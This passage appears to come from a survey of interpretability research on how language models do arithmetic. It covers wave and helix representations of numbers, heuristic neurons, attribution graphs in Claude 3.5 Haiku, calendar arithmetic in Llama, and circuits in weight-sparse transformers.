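The researchers multiplied each layer's output by the model's final weights to find its contribution to the logits for the candidate answers. Some layers raised the logits of all numbers close to the correct answer, 108, while others raised those of all numbers with the right remainder, such as the MLP in layer 33, which raised the logits of even numbers. A Fourier transform of the logits showed some long waves, and short ones with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

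Long waves narrow the answer to a range of nearby numbers, and short waves pick out a number within that range. Long waves are too flat to single out an answer on their own. For example, a wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 has fallen by only 0.00007 at 109. A wave of period 2 drops from 1 to −1 over the same step, but it is just as high at 8 and 208 as at 108.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing long or short waves from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs, or both. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

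| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| Short | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

Removing either kind of wave caused the errors that the explanation predicts. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Without short waves in attention, most errors were smaller than 6.

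The short waves seem to come from the model's original training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition alone, from random weights, it reached 94.44 percent accuracy, had no strong short waves, and was often off by one. In modular addition, by contrast, training on the task itself is enough to produce the waves. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached only 53.95 percent from random weights, but it reached 100 percent in all five runs when its number embeddings were copied from the text-trained model and held fixed.

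The researchers also looked at models without extra training. GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93 percent of cases, and GPT-4's in all cases. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 also relies on waves, but its errors are weak evidence for this, because a pupil who forgets to carry is also off by a multiple of 10. For GPT-J, they could support the idea by finding the waves inside the model.

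### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue that waves are only part of a messier mechanism. They studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, without extra training.

Researchers first replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different calculation to see which components affect the answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. When everything outside this circuit was fixed at its average activation, the correct answer kept 96 percent of its score relative to the highest-scoring answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for good performance.

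The researchers then plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. For example, one neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, but also that of 157. Another neuron might respond whenever the first number is even. Each neuron follows a simple rule, or heuristic, that narrows down the answer a little, and the correct answer gets the highest logit because many of these rules contribute to it.

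A program matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on calculations where the rule applies by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and lowered it less on other calculations. This supports the claim that the rules matter for the calculations they apply to, although the researchers defined the categories by inspecting the plots themselves.

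The account explains much less about the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail where too few rules applied, but the calculations it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower in the failures, but the account doesn't explain why.

In Pythia-6.9B, the neurons that implement the rules took on their final roles gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, with no sudden change like the one in grokking.

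### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) also examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. On all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent.

In these models, the activations for a number a contain a part that grows linearly with a, along with waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The linear part combined with one circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase with a number on each step. The full shape combines the linear part with four circles, so describing it takes nine quantities: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each period.

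To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, the researchers ran it on an addition problem and replaced the activations for the first number with the helix's values for another number. If the model uses the helix, the logit for the new answer should rise. It rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the other number's real activations. Replacing the helix with the nine directions in which the activations vary most gave a rise of 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial gave 3.09. However, the helix did worse than the nine directions for multiplication by 1.5 and division by 5, so it probably doesn't fully describe how the model represents numbers.

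Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a version of the Clock algorithm. The table shows how this would work for 36 + 59.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of angles, less full turns | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

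If all four waves had equal weight, 95 would score 4, and 94 and 96 would each score about 1.12. But 85 and 105 would score 3.81, because they differ from 95 only on the wave of period 100. This would make an error of 10 much easier to make than an error of 1, which fits GPT-J's mistakes. The waves give 95 and 195 the same score, so the straight-line part has to separate them.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into logits. The helix for a + b fits the outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly well, while later MLPs act more directly on the logits, which supports this division. The model can complete 80 percent of the sums with about 1 percent of the neurons. Replacing the pre-activations of these neurons with fitted formulas gave about 75 percent of the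 performance obtained with the real values.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities to turn the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, but they acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the calculation. Their evidence is therefore stronger for waves before and after the addition than for the Clock algorithm in particular, since the Pizza algorithm also ends with waves in a + b. The helix for a + b also had less influence in Llama than in the other two models.

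### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, with 30 million features, few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features influence one another and the answer.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths:

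- **Approximate size.** A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This in turn feeds a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a final 6 and a final 9 feed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

Suppose "near 92" covers the numbers from 88 to 97. The only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95, so the paths together give the answer. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, but it can't be off by much, because a range of more than ten numbers could contain two candidates. No step in this method carries a 1 from the last digits to the tens, because the estimate already accounts for it.

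The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The mathematical reason for such an intermediate step is that a unit that simply adds a contribution from each number can't respond only to sums of 5. Its pre-activations for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

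In related experiments, the same team suppressed the features for a final 6, and the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the new last digit is what 9 + 9 would give. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The paths are separate enough to disturb one without the other, but the graph doesn't predict every result.

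When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in text but learns to do arithmetic through a separate process that doesn't produce a description of the method. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) use such cases to warn in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that, although people who can explain a subject can usually apply it too, the two abilities may depend on different mechanisms in a language model.

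The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as the explanation implies, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

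These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given.

### Months without modular addition

Months, weekdays and hours repeat in cycles, so adding to them is the closest task in ordinary language to the modulo-113 network's addition. Language models represent months and weekdays as points on circles, so a model might find the month six months after August by moving halfway round the circle.

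Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February. When the step was no longer than one full cycle, the model answered 82 percent of month questions, 92 percent of weekday questions and 97 percent of hour questions correctly. It was surprisingly bad at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

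The researchers looked for directions in the activations that they could swap between prompts to change the answer predictably. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add with more than 95 percent success. Just after it, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the resulting month instead. The MLP therefore appears to combine the two inputs. The result isn't on the circle of months until later, and the circle becomes detectable only in layers 22 to 25.

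The best evidence that the model computes an ordinary sum before converting it to a month comes from copying activations between tasks. Copying the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer February, and copying them from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Activations from two questions with the answer March, one with a sum of 3 and the other with a sum of 15, led to different numbers, which would not have happened if the model had added modulo 12. For questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October (a sum of 30), the copied activations still produced the correct sum in 63 percent of cases, so the failure often came later, in converting the sum to a month.

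Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the MLP in layer 18. These neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the periods are the same whether the model is adding months or plain numbers. Removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent. When they were kept and all the other neurons in that MLP were removed, accuracy was 86 percent.

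Each of these neurons computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. Unlike a ReLU neuron, it can therefore directly multiply a signal from one number by a signal from the other, which matters for the hard step of the Clock. In the tasks with hours, weekdays and months, about 17 of the 28 neurons do roughly this. For example, one neuron's first sum is large for hours that are multiples of 5, and its second is large when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. It responds strongly to six hours after 15:00, where the total of 21 also leaves remainder 1. It would not respond strongly to other totals with that remainder, such as 12 + 4, so several neurons of the same period have to combine their outputs.

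Part of the mechanism is still unexplained. The drop from 95 to 86 percent comes mostly from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that other neurons with long periods also contribute. To steer the model by changing only its waves, the researchers had to make the waves ten times larger than normal. They also didn't investigate how the model turns 14 into February.

### A number in reserve

The models discussed so far can write an answer such as 95 as one token. Gemma4-12B-it, which accepts images as well as text, has to write a 9 and then a 5. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) asked whether this model represents a number the same way in addition and subtraction problems, and in problems given as text and as images.

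In layer 43 of 48, the study found 22 directions for each of these four conditions. Swapping the values along these directions between two problems also swapped the answers in 69 to 86 percent of cases. Directions from text problems and image problems were only partly interchangeable. For the same operation, reusing one format's directions in the other gave 53.2 percent of the effect, or 91.4 percent after a rotation and a change of scale. The model arranges the numbers in much the same pattern in both formats, but along different directions.

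Nine of the 22 directions affect which digit the model writes next. The other 13 have no direct effect on the digit logits, but they still encode the number. The researchers took the nine directions from a problem with one answer, such as 52, and combined them with the 13 from a problem with another, such as 57. The model still wrote 5 first, and in 77.6 percent of such cases its next digit came from the second answer (7 in this example). The full result is thus present before the model writes anything. A second model, Ministral-3-14B, gave similar results.

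The findings on waves were less consistent. Swapping only the most wave-like directions produced 84 percent of the effect of a full swap in Llama3.1-8B, but 23 percent in Gemma. Juan and colleagues conclude that Gemma's representation is more distributed. Gemma also writes numbers one digit at a time, which might explain part of the difference. Kantamneni and Tegmark had expected models that split numbers into digits to need additional algorithms. Because layer 43 is close to the output, the result provides little evidence about how Gemma adds in earlier layers.

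### How far the findings conflict

The studies mostly agree on how the models represent numbers. Apart from Gemma, the models contain some estimate of a number's size and short-period waves or features for its last digit. This much carries over from the small networks, although the periods differ. The modulo-113 network's frequencies vary between training runs, while language models share periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit numbers written in base ten.

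Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark disagree more about the algorithm, but some of that disagreement is about what to call the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues would describe a neuron that is active for even sums as following a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as a wave of period 2 in a + b. A network can also rely on many partial clues and still implement an algorithm. The modulo-113 network adds up several frequencies, each of which barely separates the correct answer from the next best. It still gets the correct answer almost every time, though, while GPT-J gets nearly a fifth of its sums wrong.

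The month experiments suggest that Llama-3.1-8B computes the sum as an intermediate result rather than only raising the logits of likely answers. If the copied activations had only promoted the token "14", the model would have answered 14 to a question about months, but it answered February. This doesn't refute the bag of heuristics, because Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons whose output feeds later layers. The evidence best supports the view that many neurons with simple rules together build up a sum that later layers use.

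Zhou and colleagues attributed modular addition mainly to attention layers, while later studies found that MLPs do most of the computation. A finding by Kantamneni and Tegmark may reconcile these results. Some late attention heads in GPT-J write periodic functions of a + b to the logits, but they get them from earlier MLPs. An attention layer can therefore output the right remainder without computing it, and GPT-2-XL may contain such heads too.

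Each account leaves a different part of the behaviour unexplained.

| Study | Model | How much the account covers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Circuit keeps 96% of the correct answer's relative score; rules match 91% of its main neurons | Why particular calculations fail |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Formulas for neurons give about 75% of the real neurons' performance | How MLPs produce waves in a + b |
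| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts tried | Attention patterns and most other mechanisms |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 86% accuracy, down from 95%, with 28 neurons left in one MLP | How a sum becomes a month |
| Juan and colleagues | Gemma4-12B-it | 69 to 86% of swaps give the intended answer | How the model computes the number |

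These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the accounts. None of the accounts matches the modulo-113 case, where formulas could replace most of the neurons without loss of accuracy. Several of the teams also tested only problems the model answers correctly, which makes the experiments cleaner but leaves out the errors. ARC would expect a full explanation to predict those errors.

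### Training models with fewer connections

A different approach is to train a language model whose circuits are easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and the model is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

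Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the model was fixed at its average activations. When sparse and ordinary, dense models predicted equally well overall, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

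One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron is active for either kind of opening mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

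Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both lists. Among 20 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of 0.1, so the model wrongly closes only one.

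Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. The same trick worked on dense models of similar ability. These results are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Greater sparsity makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even the small circuits each took a researcher about a day of work, and the three they explained by hand were ones that looked simple.

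Researchers have also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back, so that layers from the two could work together. The results are preliminary. If this worked on a large scale, researchers would not need to replace capable models with sparse ones, but they would still have to show that the sparse model computes its answers in the same way as the dense one.

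Most of a sparse model's weights lie outside the circuits examined so far. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore sampled individual non-zero weights from the MLPs and tested whether a short description could identify when each one matters. For each weight, a language model read the passages where removing it changed the sparse model's predictions most, then wrote a small program to pick out such passages.

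To score a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the program marked it as important. If removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it in the selected places lowers the loss to 2.002, the description recovers 80 percent of the effect. A description passed if it selected no more than half of the text, restoring the weight in the selected places recovered at least 75 percent of the effect, and restoring it only in the other places recovered at most 25 percent.

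| Model | Weights that pass on new text | Weights that pass reliably on ten further samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which matches neither column. The two models trained on stories offer the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. In that comparison, sparsity raised the figure for the stricter test about sixfold. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed the stricter test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested descriptions only of when a weight matters, which is easier than explaining what it contributes. Even so, at least 85 percent of the non-zero weights they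 sampled had no reliable description.
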